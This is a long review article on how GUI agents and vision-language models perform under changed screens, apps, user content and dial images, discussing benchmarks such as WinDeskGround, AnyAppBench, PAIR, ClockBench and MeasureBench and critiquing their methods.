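They first varied one factor at a time. The number of open windows had little effect on the three best models, which scored roughly 70 to 80% with up to 12 open. But their scores fell from above 75% when the target was fully visible to below 20% when only 30 to 50% of it was visible.

Look-alike elements made little difference, but Zhao and colleagues placed the windows containing them behind the target's window. A model could therefore do well by preferring whatever was in front, and the researchers acknowledge that this placement may understate the problem. In one failure they describe, the model UGround clicked a "Like" icon in the background although the intended one was plainly visible in front.

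The benchmark also has five difficulty levels that raise all three factors together. The level 2 to 5 results below are for InfiGUI-G1-7B, the most accurate of the five models at levels 3 and 4. The last two columns come from a human check of the test items.

| Level | Windows | Share of target visible | Hit rate | Items with a correct box | Items with several valid targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
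| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 98.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 97.4% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 91.6% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | 10–11% | 79.6% | 15.4% |

About a fifth of the boxes at level 5 are wrong, so even a perfect model would probably lose many points. But labeling errors can't explain a hit rate near 10%, and the labels at levels 2 and 3 are accurate enough to show that the decline starts well before the hardest scenes.

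These scores probably exaggerate how often an agent would fail in practice. A person who sees a button half covered by another window will often bring the button's window to the front before clicking it. That step can't earn credit in WinDeskGround because the test uses still images and accepts only a click on the target.

### Naming the same target in different ways

The screen can also stay fixed while the instruction changes. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, EACL 2026) presents a test with 100 Windows screenshots and about 17 valid descriptions of one target in each. For example, a user might ask for the "Pictures" icon or describe it as the icon between "Table" and "Online Pictures". GPT-4.1 wrote and checked the descriptions, and people reviewed the 1,712 that remained.

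The study covers 12 models, including OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent released in January 2025. The table gives the share of clicks that missed the target for four of them.

| Model | Varied descriptions | Reworded instructions | Varied descriptions, smaller window on a desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 33.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 38.9% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 1.3% | 39.9% |
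| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 4.8% | 73.1% |

Spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases did little harm. Models missed more often as descriptions gave fewer visual details, and most often when descriptions relied on position alone. This supports the relational result in GUI-Perturbed with a wider range of models, at least one of them commercial. But the comparison with rewording isn't quite fair, because Jandial and colleagues reworded only the clearest instructions, which the models were already likely to get right.

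Jandial and colleagues also found that descriptions based only on relative position often matched more than one element, so they added visual details. The relational instructions in GUI-Perturbed come from a template, so its reviewers may have missed a few ambiguous ones.

The last column of the table comes from placing each screenshot as a smaller window on a desktop background. Misses rose sharply. In WinDeskGround, where windows keep their original size, adding more windows did little harm. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that the target's size matters more than clutter. But enlarging the target doesn't reliably help. When Jandial and colleagues cropped the image tightly around the target, UI-TARS-1.5's miss rate rose from 21% to 33%, perhaps because the crop removed surroundings that help a model recognize the target.

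Performance on ordinary benchmarks was a poor guide to consistency. UI-TARS-1.5 beats Operator on ScreenSpot-Pro by 61.6 to 36.6% but missed more often here.

*BiGrounder* (2026) measures this kind of inconsistency by using four equivalent instructions for each of 564 elements. It counts how many elements a model finds with at least one wording and how many it finds with all four. A large gap between the two counts means that success often depends on the wording. An average over all the instructions would not reveal this, because a model could get the same average by always finding some elements and never finding others.

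### Dark mode, large text and orientation

Researchers have studied everyday display settings less carefully than zoom. Dark mode is an obvious candidate for a paired test because an app can show the same screen in light and dark colors.

*UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,759 screens from Chinese apps, including light and dark modes, standard and large text, and tablets in both orientations. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL had to spot display faults, such as text spilling out of a button, rather than click on anything.

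The models did badly. Xiang and colleagues report average F1 scores of 20% for detecting text overflowing its container, 31% for overlapping containers and 11% for contradictory information across several screens. An F1 score is high only when a model finds most of the faults and raises few false alarms. These averages pool the display modes, so we can't tell from them whether dark mode or large text made the task harder. But they suggest that an agent may not notice when a larger text size has broken a layout.

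A small experiment in *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) shows that the effect of dark mode can depend on how an agent finds its targets. The system replays recorded tasks by looking for stored images of the controls, and tries other methods if that fails. The stored images worked for 74% of lookups in the baseline runs and for none in dark mode, but all nine dark-mode runs succeeded because the fallback methods took over. An in-app zoom had little effect on image matching. Matching stored pixels is much cruder than what a vision-language model does, so its failure in dark mode is weak evidence about such models. Nine runs across three apps are also too few to measure the success rate precisely.

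*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) separately tests properties that GUI-Perturbed's restyling changes together. Six of the seven background colors it tested had a statistically significant effect on the agents, as did the two largest of six font sizes. None of the four changes of placement, such as moving an element to a sidebar, had a significant effect. A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, and with dozens of tests, a few would reach significance by chance. Still, the consistent results for background color suggest that it should be tested separately.

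*Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports limited robustness to rearranged layouts and new visual styles in a test based on 729 websites. Most of the tasks involve answering questions about a page rather than clicking. *RealGUINoise* (2026) shrinks text and controls partway through an agent's task.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results on GUI-Perturbed or WinDeskGround for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from *GlassGround*, which includes results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The researchers chose these two partly for their efficiency, since an assistant on smart glasses has to respond quickly.

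The researchers showed each screenshot on a real phone and photographed it with four head-worn devices in four kinds of light, from a dark room to direct sun. The instruction and the target stayed the same. They tested the two commercial models on a subset of the 3,250 tasks.

| Model | Original screenshot | Shrunken screenshot | Shrunken, with a second look | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.2% | 90.1% | 96.5% | 70.3% |
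| GPT-6 Luna | 95.8% | 86.6% | 90.4% | 58.4% |
| Average of ten open models | 94.8% | 85.4% | 92.2% | 48.5% |

Shrinking the screen lowered the two newer models' scores by 7 and 9 points, only a little less than it lowered the open models' scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered nearly all of the loss when it got a second look at an enlarged crop, so the small image still contained enough detail to find the target. Factors other than size also matter, because the same model scored 95.0% when the shrunken screen was also tilted and placed against a background, as in the camera's view.

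Photographs caused a much larger drop. For the open models, nearly two-thirds of it remained after the researchers accounted for size, tilt and background. Blur, reflections and the camera's image processing are likely causes of this remaining drop. Claude's lead over GPT-6 Luna should be read with some caution because an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, drafted the instructions. People checked all of them, but the wording might still suit a model from the same family.

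Small targets were also a problem for somewhat older flagship models. In *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 74.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro without help, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.4%. Letting the models zoom in step by step, guided by a list of detected text and controls, raised their scores to 87.9% and 82.3%. These gains were unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test). The list gave the models extra information, so not all of the gain came from making the target larger.

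Some of GlassGround's instructions identify a target mainly by its position, but the scores above combine them with other kinds of instructions. The scores therefore don't show how much trouble newer models still have with relational instructions, which lowered the small models' scores the most. Wang and colleagues have released GUI-Perturbed's test items and the program that makes them, so testers could run current models on the original 390 items, then on newly altered pages in case the released ones are in the models' training data.

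## Tests that keep the task and change the app or the user

Someone who can add a contact in one phone app can usually do it in another, even if the menus differ. AndroidWorld can't show whether an agent can do the same, because it ties each task to a particular app. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a 100% score on AndroidWorld from a system that splits tasks into parts, but an agent could reach that score by mastering only the benchmark's 20 apps. Newer tests therefore keep the request the same and change either the app or the user's content in it.

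### How AnyAppBench swaps the app

Using AnyAppBench, Tran and colleagues found that success in one app doesn't reliably transfer to others. The benchmark covers ten categories of app, such as contacts, calendars and maps, with ten task templates in each. Of its 52 apps, 11 come from AndroidWorld and 41 are new. Each template is run in every app in its category, which gives 520 task-app pairs.

The instruction, the starting state and the condition for success stay the same when the app changes. For example, an agent told to set an alarm for 6 p.m. succeeds in any clock app if an enabled alarm for that time exists at the end. Clock apps store alarms in different ways, so each pair of task and app has its own checking program.

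Tran and colleagues picked new apps whose interfaces differed from one another and fixed the list before testing any agent. They kept a pair only if a person could complete the task with the six actions available to the agents: tap, long press, swipe, type, press a key and wait. At each step, an agent sees a screenshot and a filtered accessibility tree.

The benchmark has two main measures, both based on the success rate in each app, with every app counting equally. The gap is the average success rate in the new apps minus the average in the original ones, so a negative gap means that agents do worse in new apps. The spread is the standard deviation of the success rates across the new apps. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time in each of three new apps has a spread of zero. One that succeeds 0%, 30% and 60% of the time has the same average but a spread of 24 points, so a user would need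 to know which app it will use to predict how often it will succeed.

### Results in original and new apps

Tran and colleagues tested 13 agents. Two of them combine a commercial model that plans with a separate model that finds the place to click. The other 11 succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points.

The table separates the 48 templates that AnyAppBench inherited from AndroidWorld from the 52 that Tran and colleagues added.

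| Agent | Inherited tasks, original apps | Inherited tasks, new apps | Gap, inherited tasks | Gap, added tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | −29.0 | −20.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | −18.6 | −18.8 |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | −25.3 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.4% | 25.3% | −13.0 | −12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | −3.0 | −5.7 |
| Average of all 13 | 46.0% | 32.7% | −13.3 | −13.8 |

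Every agent did worse in new apps on both groups of tasks. Those that did well in the original apps tended to lose the most points, partly because an agent that starts at 21% can lose at most 21 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost a larger share of its successes than Qwen3-VL-8B, 36% compared with 14%. The 13 agents don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These models may well score higher in both sets of apps, but the results for older models don't suggest that the gap shrinks as scores rise.

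The spread averaged 29 points on the inherited tasks, which was larger than the gap, so the choice of new app mattered more than whether the app was new. The next table shows the average success rate of all 13 agents in five of the categories, calculated from the paper's results for individual apps.

| Category | Original app | New apps |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 83% | 68%, 66%, 56%, 42%, 31% |
| Text messages | 74% | 71%, 65%, 59% |
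| Contacts | 70% | 49%, 33%, 27%, 14% |
| File manager | 48% | 57%, 54%, 35%, 32% |
| Maps | 33% | 38%, 34% |

Compared with the original apps, agents did better in two of the new file managers and slightly better in both new map apps, but much worse in every new contacts app. GPT-5.1, for instance, created a contact in Google Contacts and marked it as a favorite. In an app called Right Contact, it typed the same name and number but never finished saving the contact or marking it as a favorite.

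With only 11 original apps, a single one can shift the result a lot. The paper is inconsistent about which of two clock apps is the original. Its per-app results give a gap of about −15 points across the 13 agents if Google Clock is the original, as in the table above, and about −10 if the app called Clock is. The published 95% confidence interval for the 11 agents, −14.1 to −9.1, comes from resampling individual combinations of agent, app and task, so it probably understates how much the gap would change with a different choice of apps.

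### Would a list of steps help?

An agent might fail in a new app because it can't identify the steps a task requires. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task from the instruction alone, without access to the app. A list could include saving the contact, for example, but not where to find the save button. Five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters then attempted the tasks with and without the lists.

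The lists made little difference. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories and fell by 3.5 in the other five. In the categories where the lists helped, they added 6.2 points in the original apps and 2.3 in the new ones, although this difference could be due to chance. Not knowing the general steps therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, at least for small models.

The lists may have been part of the problem. A plan written without seeing the app can be wrong for it, and success in calendar apps fell by 7.3 points. A list based on the app's manual would test more fairly whether instructions can make up for unfamiliarity.

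### Labels for failed runs

Tran and colleagues also tried to classify the failures directly. A program decides whether a run succeeded, and a model acting as a judge then assigns one of six labels to each failed run:

- Planning: the agent chose a wrong step, left one out or stopped too early.
- Grounding: the plan was reasonable, but the agent acted on the wrong element.
- Mixed: planning and grounding errors both mattered.
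- Execution or tooling: the plan and target were right, but a command was malformed, timed out or otherwise failed.
- Environment or evaluator: the app, the simulated phone or possibly the checking program was at fault.
- Unknown: the evidence doesn't support any other label.

Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 4,529 failed runs, and Qwen3-VL-30B labeled the same runs as a check. People labeled a sample of 559 failures. Gemini's label matched the human label for 45.1% of the sample, and Qwen's matched for 36.4%. Labeling every failure a grounding error would have matched 35%, because people chose that label for 194 of the 559 failures.

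Gemini's agreement with the human labels rose to 75.3% when the six labels were reduced to two groups, with planning, grounding and mixed errors in one and everything else in the other. A judge that always chose the first group would do nearly as well, because 71% of the human labels fall into it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35 for Gemini on the two groups. Only one person labeled each run, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed.

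The two judges also labeled the same failures differently. Gemini labeled most of them as planning failures, while Qwen labeled most as grounding or execution failures. They assigned the same label to 26% of the runs. Both attributed a somewhat larger share of failures to operating the interface in new apps. Under Gemini, the share of execution failures rose from 11.3% in original apps to 18.3% in new ones, and under Qwen, the share of grounding failures rose from 42.2% to 46.7%. Because the judges agreed so rarely, these shifts are weak evidence about why agents fail in new apps.

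Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed every run in Chrono, one of the new clock apps, although every other agent completed at least a third of the inherited tasks there. When a separate model chose where to click, Gemini completed 93% of all the Chrono tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 77%. Both models could evidently choose the right steps, so they failed either because they clicked in the wrong places or because some technical fault affected their runs.

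### Unfamiliar apps or harder ones?

Agents may do worse in the new apps because they saw less of them in training, or because those apps are harder to use. An app that hides its save button in a menu would be hard for an agent that had never seen any contacts app, and perhaps for a person too.

A person could complete every pair, so none of the tasks is impossible. This check doesn't show that the new apps are as easy as the old ones, because a pair passes whether the person needs five taps or fifteen.

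On average, agents lost about as much on the tasks inherited from AndroidWorld as on the tasks that Tran and colleagues added. If agents had merely memorized AndroidWorld's tasks, they should have lost much less on the added ones, so memorized tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But both groups of tasks run in the same apps, so harder apps could also have lowered the scores on both.

Some agents' results are consistent with having memorized tasks. UI Voyager-4B scored 53.9% on inherited tasks in the original apps but 23.2% on added tasks in the same apps, and nearly all of its loss in new apps was on inherited tasks, as one would expect from an agent tuned on AndroidWorld. But Qwen3-VL-30B lost more in new apps on added tasks (18.7 points) than on inherited ones (3.2 points), so results for single agents are weak evidence for either explanation.

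Agents could also look up controls by name in the accessibility tree, so the gap doesn't measure only how well they interpret images of the screen. Apps differ in how well they label their controls for screen readers, and a new app with poor labels would be harder for an agent even if it looked much like the old one. Repeating the test with screenshots alone would show how much the tree affects the gap.

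The clearest way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty would be to divide the apps into two sets, train one copy of a model on each set, and test both copies on all the apps. If familiarity matters, each copy should do better in the apps it trained on. If one set is harder, both copies should do worse there. A simpler check would be to give the same tasks to people who have never used any of the apps and count their mistakes and extra taps. If they also struggled more in the 41 new apps, difficulty would explain at least part of the gap.

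AnyAppBench therefore shows that a score from one app overstates how well an agent will do in other apps with the same function, though it doesn't yet show that unfamiliarity is the cause.

### Training in some apps and testing in others

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran half of such an experiment in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*. They split AndroidWorld's tasks into training and test sets in three ways to create the benchmark AndroidWorld-Generalization. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS on each training set by rewarding it for completed tasks.

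| Test | What is new in the test | Test tasks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen instance | Details such as names and dates | 234 | 21.8 points |
| Unseen template | The type of task, in apps from training | 54 | 15.7 points |
| Unseen app | The app and the type of task | 48 | 8.3 points |

The three gains come from the same number of training steps. The paper's abstract gives a larger gain for unseen instances, 26.1 points, but it comes from a run that started with easy tasks and added harder ones, and was tested on all 116 AndroidWorld templates. Comparing that figure with the other two gains would exaggerate the contrast.

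Training helps less as the test moves further from what the model practiced. A second training method produced gains in the same order, at 17.1, 15.7 and 8.3 points. The tasks' average difficulty rating was almost identical across the sets, so harder test tasks are less likely to explain the smaller gains here than in AnyAppBench.

The result for new apps is based on few cases, though. A gain of 8.3 points on 48 tasks is only four more successes. The test set has five apps, and eight of its 16 templates come from one recipe app, Broccoli. According to *CoAdapt-GUI*, the trained model completed only 27.1% of these tasks.

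This test also changes the app and the task together. If an agent learned to create calendar events and then fails to delete a recipe, the cause may be the new app or the new type of task. AnyAppBench avoids this by keeping the task fixed, but its designers don't know what most of the agents saw in training. Gu and colleagues know which apps the model practiced in, but not everything UI-TARS had seen before they started.

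Practice in the five new apps raised success by another 10.4 points. The practice tasks were the same types as the test tasks, so the model may have learned the tasks rather than the apps.

Similarity between apps seems to help as well. In the larger version of AndroidWorld built for *CoAdapt-GUI*, a Qwen3-VL-8B model trained in 12 apps completed 47.2% of tasks in new apps from categories it had trained on and 29.4% in new apps from other categories. The two groups had different tasks, so task difficulty may again explain some of the gap.

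### Same app, different user

Park, Shim and Gong (*Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, 2026) tested how much a user's own content affects an agent. They built PAIR, a system that fills simulated apps with posts, chats and songs for invented users. The ten apps include Reddit, Spotify, WeChat and Alipay.

PAIR ranks each app's posts, songs or videos by how closely they match a written profile of a user's interests, then fills the user's lists with the best matches. Most lists have 20 items. The menus and the app's behavior are the same for every user.

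Each of ten users gets 120 tasks, made from three templates per app. In half of the tasks, the target is an item all ten users have, and in the other half it comes from the user's own content. Half of the instructions name the target as it appears on the screen. The rest describe it, for example as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas".

Park and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, including UI-TARS-1.5 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The models received screenshots but no accessibility tree, so PAIR is a more direct test of screen reading than AnyAppBench. On average, the models completed 50.0% of the tasks, with 59.3% completed when the instruction named the target and 40.7% when the instruction described it.

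Average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users, a difference of 9.31 points. The largest difference between users was 6.94 points when the target and wording were the same for everyone, and 13.6 points when targets came from the users' own content.

Each user's average covers 720 runs. If the runs were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, the best and worst of ten users would typically differ by about 6 points by chance alone. The runs share tasks and models, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that personal content may not explain the entire 9.31-point difference.

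Consistency is a more practical measure for someone who plans to offer an agent to many people. Park and colleagues measured how often a model completed the same kind of task for all ten users. This happened 17 to 26% of the time, depending on the model, though each model completed about half of the tasks overall.

### Where personal content causes trouble

To find out where the runs went wrong, Park and colleagues divided each task into subgoals. Opening a liked video, for instance, means opening the "Me" page, then the personal space, then the list of liked videos, and then the right video. Some subgoals involve screens that look the same for every user, while others involve content that varies. They scored only the subgoals that the agent got far enough to attempt.

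| Model | Subgoals completed, shared content | Subgoals completed, personal content | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 85.3% | 69.9% | 15.4 points |
| MAI-UI-8B | 86.2% | 71.0% | 15.2 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 14.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 79.3% | 67.2% | 12.1 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 77.4% | 69.1% | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 67.6% | 7.0 points |

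All six models did worse where content was personal, but the steps also differed in difficulty. Finding one video among 20 is harder than tapping a fixed menu button, whoever the videos belong to. The average difference was 12.0 points overall and 14.4 when the target came from the user's own content, so most of it probably comes from having to search a list. To isolate the effect of personal content, a tester could compare lists of equal length, one filled with items that resemble the target and one with unrelated items.

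The errors suggest that similar items are a problem. Agents often chose the wrong item, especially when they needed to scroll down to reach the target. In one Reddit task, Qwen3-VL-30B opened a post with a similar title before the right one had come into view. In a Bilibili task, the correct video was already on the screen, but GUI-Owl opened another from the same list. Both instructions gave the target's exact title.

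PAIR may make such mistakes more common than on a real phone, because it chooses items that match the same few interests. Some descriptive instructions may also fit more than one item, since Park and colleagues scored every task, including those with unresolved warnings from their automatic review. That could explain part of the low success on those instructions, but not the failures when the instruction gave the exact title.

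Park and colleagues also used the results as a training signal for RePAIR, a method that rewards a model for completing subgoals that involve personal content.

### Records from real phones

Park and colleagues also looked for the same effect in records of real use from *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues recruited 95 people to record tasks on their own Android phones for a month. When participants wanted to do something on their phone, they could write the goal in one sentence and then carry it out while an app saved the screenshots and their actions. This produced 21,437 recordings across 506 apps. The dataset was built to test whether agents could guess what a user wanted and imitate how that user liked to do it.

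Park and colleagues reused 12,016 of the recordings, from 83 users. At each step, they gave a model the recorded screen, the goal and the person's earlier actions, and had it predict the next action. They grouped consecutive steps on the same screen into segments and counted a segment as a success only if the model predicted every action in it correctly. They treated a screen as personal if it contained any text that appeared for just one user of that app.

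The paper gives two figures for how much worse the models did on personal screens. Its introduction reports a drop of 6.41 points, from 31.12% to 24.71%, on segments with a labeled target. A later section reports a drop of 4.88 points without that restriction. The appendix mentions a full set of 60,383 segments and a smaller set of 29,640 in which the control that leads to the next screen has a text label. The larger drop probably comes from the smaller set, but the paper doesn't say so. The 4.88-point figure is safer to quote for the records as a whole.

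Neither figure isolates the effect of personal content. By this definition, 86% of the segments are personal, partly because numbers and times count as text. The other 14% may come from easier apps or simpler screens. Park and colleagues did not control for the app, the task or the number of actions in a segment, and length alone could have a large effect. A model that gets each action right 70% of the time would succeed on only 49% of two-action segments.

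Click scoring could also miss the mistakes that PAIR revealed. A click counts as correct if its distance from where the person tapped is within 14% of the screen's diagonal. On a 1080×2400 phone screen, that is about 370 pixels, or a third of the screen's width, so a model that opened the chat directly above the right one could still get credit. The real records are consistent with PAIR's finding that personal content makes screens harder to use, but PAIR's controlled comparison is better evidence.

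## Tests on clocks, gauges and other dials

The reading on a dial depends on where a hand or needle points, so a model has little text to match with its instruction, whereas an agent searching a list of chats can at least look for the same words on the screen.

Dials are also unusually well suited to controlled tests. Most people can read a clock, so a tester can find out how hard a new face is by showing it to a few people. AnyAppBench had no such check for its new apps. Each dial has one correct reading, within a small margin, so a program can mark the model's answer. The tester can also draw the same time on any number of new faces, varying the numerals, hands or lighting.

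### How ClockBench works

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar made 36 clock faces from scratch, some with Roman numerals, mirrored layouts or colorful backgrounds. Each face appears with five different settings, for a total of 180 clocks. Of these, 37 show impossible times, such as an hour hand pointing straight at 3 while the minute hand shows half past. Safar keeps the full set private so that developers can't train on it, but offers a small public sample.

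In ClockBench, a model first decides whether the time shown on each clock is possible. If it is, the model must give the hours, minutes and seconds, plus any date shown, in a fixed format that a program can check. The margin for error depends on the clock and is wider when there is only an hour hand. In three more questions, the model must add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle and convert the time to another time zone. Models that read a clock correctly almost always got these right too, so the score for reading the time is the useful one.

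At the launch, Safar compared 11 models with five people. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people, an hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest ones. Random guessing would also give a median error of three hours, because its errors on a 12-hour dial would be spread evenly from zero to six hours.

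Grok 4 came last with 0.7%. It called 63% of the clocks impossible, about three times the true share.

### From 13% to two-thirds in a year

| Date | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Undated later leaderboard | Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| 2026 AI Index | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| 16 September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

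The third row comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report's highlights give the top score as 50.1%, but 50.6% is probably right, because 91 out of 180 clocks is 50.6% and no whole number of clocks gives 50.1%. The last row, which covers 36 models, comes from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) and appears to be the latest published leaderboard result.

The scores aren't all on the same scale. The launch scores seem to count only the 143 clocks with possible times. Grok 4's 0.7%, for example, matches one clock in 143 but no whole number of clocks out of 180. Later scores fit a total of 180, so they probably include credit for spotting impossible times. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at the launch and has 18.9% on the ClockBench site. On the later scale, a model that called every clock impossible would score 20.6%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

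If this reading of the scores is right, GPT-5.6 Sol Max read 120 of the 180 clocks correctly, and between 83 and 120 of those showed possible times. The score comparable to the original 13.3% would then be between 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be a very large improvement in one year.

There are no published ClockBench results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 as automatic clock readers for *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* because of their ClockBench performance. They still checked both models against a specialized clock-reading network and three people, because they considered vision-language models unreliable on precise geometry.

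### Gauges and meters

Clocks are unusual dials because two or three hands share a face. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test, MeasureBench. It has 1,272 photographs of 26 types of instrument, including pressure gauges, thermometers and water meters, and 1,170 computer-generated images. An answer is correct if the unit is right and the number falls within a set interval, such as 64 ± 2 psi for one pressure gauge.

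The table shows the accuracy of two of the 18 models on the photographs.

| Type of display | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| Dial | 31.5% | 18.3% |
| Linear scale, such as a ruler | 21.9% | 15.2% |
| Composite, such as a water meter with digits and dials | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| All photographs | 30.2% | 19.8% |

Both models gave the right unit for 96% of the photographs, so they could nearly always tell what the instrument measured. They also seemed to know how to read it. Three models shown an electricity meter with five small dials correctly described how to read it, but then misread almost every pointer. Detailed reading instructions raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and letting models reason for longer helped little.

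The models sometimes reached the correct answer without reading the instrument properly, so their scores overstate how well they could see. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the divisions on a measuring cylinder, but a later mistake happened to cancel the error. GPT-5-Mini wavered between several readings of an ammeter and settled on the right one, apparently by luck. GPT-5-Mini outscored the larger GPT-5 on the photographs by about two points, and lucky guesses may account for some of that lead.

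### The "10:10" habit

Some models often answer "10:10" regardless of the time shown. On MeasureBench's clock photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave this answer 72.88% of the time, compared with 20.34% for GPT-5, 11.86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for Llama 4 Scout. Lin, Liu and colleagues had deliberately avoided photographs of clocks at 10:10, so hardly any of these answers could be right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also answered "10:10" for half of the generated images, where the times were random; if every minute were equally likely, about one image in 720 would show that time.

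The likely source is advertising, where watches almost always show 10:10. Image generators show the same bias. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 of them for pictures of three clocks. When the request gave no time, 67% of the pictures had all three clocks at 10:10. Image generators also learn from large collections of photographs, so a bias in the photographs would explain why models favor 10:10 both when drawing clocks and when reading them. Further training on clocks with evenly spread times also cut the share of "10:10" answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 24% to 3%.

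A model could therefore train on thousands of clock designs and still learn very little about telling the time. If most of the clocks show 10:10, it can do well in training by recognizing a clock and answering 10:10. Anyone checking a training set for gaps would need to count how often each time appears as well as how many clocks there are.

The habit of answering "10:10" explains only some of the errors. GPT-5 gave that answer for a fifth of the clock photographs but misread more than four-fifths of all the dials.

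### The same reading in a different light

*State Beyond Appearance* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perturbation test on generated clocks and half-circle gauges. The test changes the camera angle, the lighting (including reflections and blur), or both, without changing the dial's reading. The table shows how often models gave exactly the right reading.

| Model | Clocks, clean | Clocks, both changes | Gauges, clean | Gauges, both changes |
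|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 20.1% | 16.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3% | 3.1% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Every score fell, but the models had already scored so low on the clean images that their scores could not fall far. The drop is clearer if answers within five minutes of the true time count as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro then falls from 41.0% on clean clocks to 25.4% with both changes, and Molmo2-8B falls from 63.6% to 29.8%.

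Hu and colleagues then examined the numbers that Qwen3-VL-4B's vision encoder produces for each image. If the encoder sorted dials by their reading, images of the same time would have similar numbers regardless of lighting. For 77% of images, the image with the most similar numbers showed the same reading. But groups of images with the same reading overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means clean separation. Times as close as 12:00 and 12:01, which differ by six degrees of the minute hand, were hard to tell apart.

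The researchers conclude that the encoder organizes dials more by appearance than by the value they show. That may well be true, but the 77% figure suggests that the encoder isn't the only problem. The full model gave the exact time for only about 5% of clean clocks, so some of the information the encoder captured may be lost before the model answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because finding a matching image is easier than stating the time.

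### Short pointers

*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026) describes a simpler experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study is informal and lists Opus 4.7 as a co-author. The test image was a half-circle with the letters A to S around the edge and a line pointing from the center towards one of them. The line could have any of 37 angles and three lengths, and each model saw every combination five times.

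| Length of pointer | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the letters | 100% | 94% |
| Three-quarters as long | 51% | 47% |
| Half as long | 53% | 27% |

Some of the errors were enormous. With the half-length pointer, Opus 4.7 sometimes chose the letter at the opposite end of the scale.

When the pointer touches a letter, a model can report the letter at its tip. With a shorter pointer, it has to work out where the line would end if extended, which is closer to reading an angle. The perfect score for long pointers may therefore be weak evidence of how well Opus 4.7 reads angles. An hour hand usually stops well short of the numerals, so the same weakness could affect how it reads clocks.

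Even with both clock hands lengthened, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each read only 29 of 50 clocks correctly, partly because hands of similar length were easy to confuse. With a red hour hand, a blue minute hand and a prompt explaining the colors, Sonnet 4.6 got 43 right and Opus 4.7 got 38. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the hour hand was close to the next numeral. At 7:45, for example, both models answered 8:45.

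The models corrected some of these errors when reminded to use the last numeral the hour hand had passed. But both then read 1:15 as 12:15, and their overall scores barely changed. The clock tests used only ten different times, so their percentages are rough. The effect of pointer length on the letter scale is much too large to be noise, at least for these two models.

### Too few images or weak reading of angles?

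These results leave two main explanations. Models may have seen too few varied dials, or they may be poor at reading angles however many dials they see.

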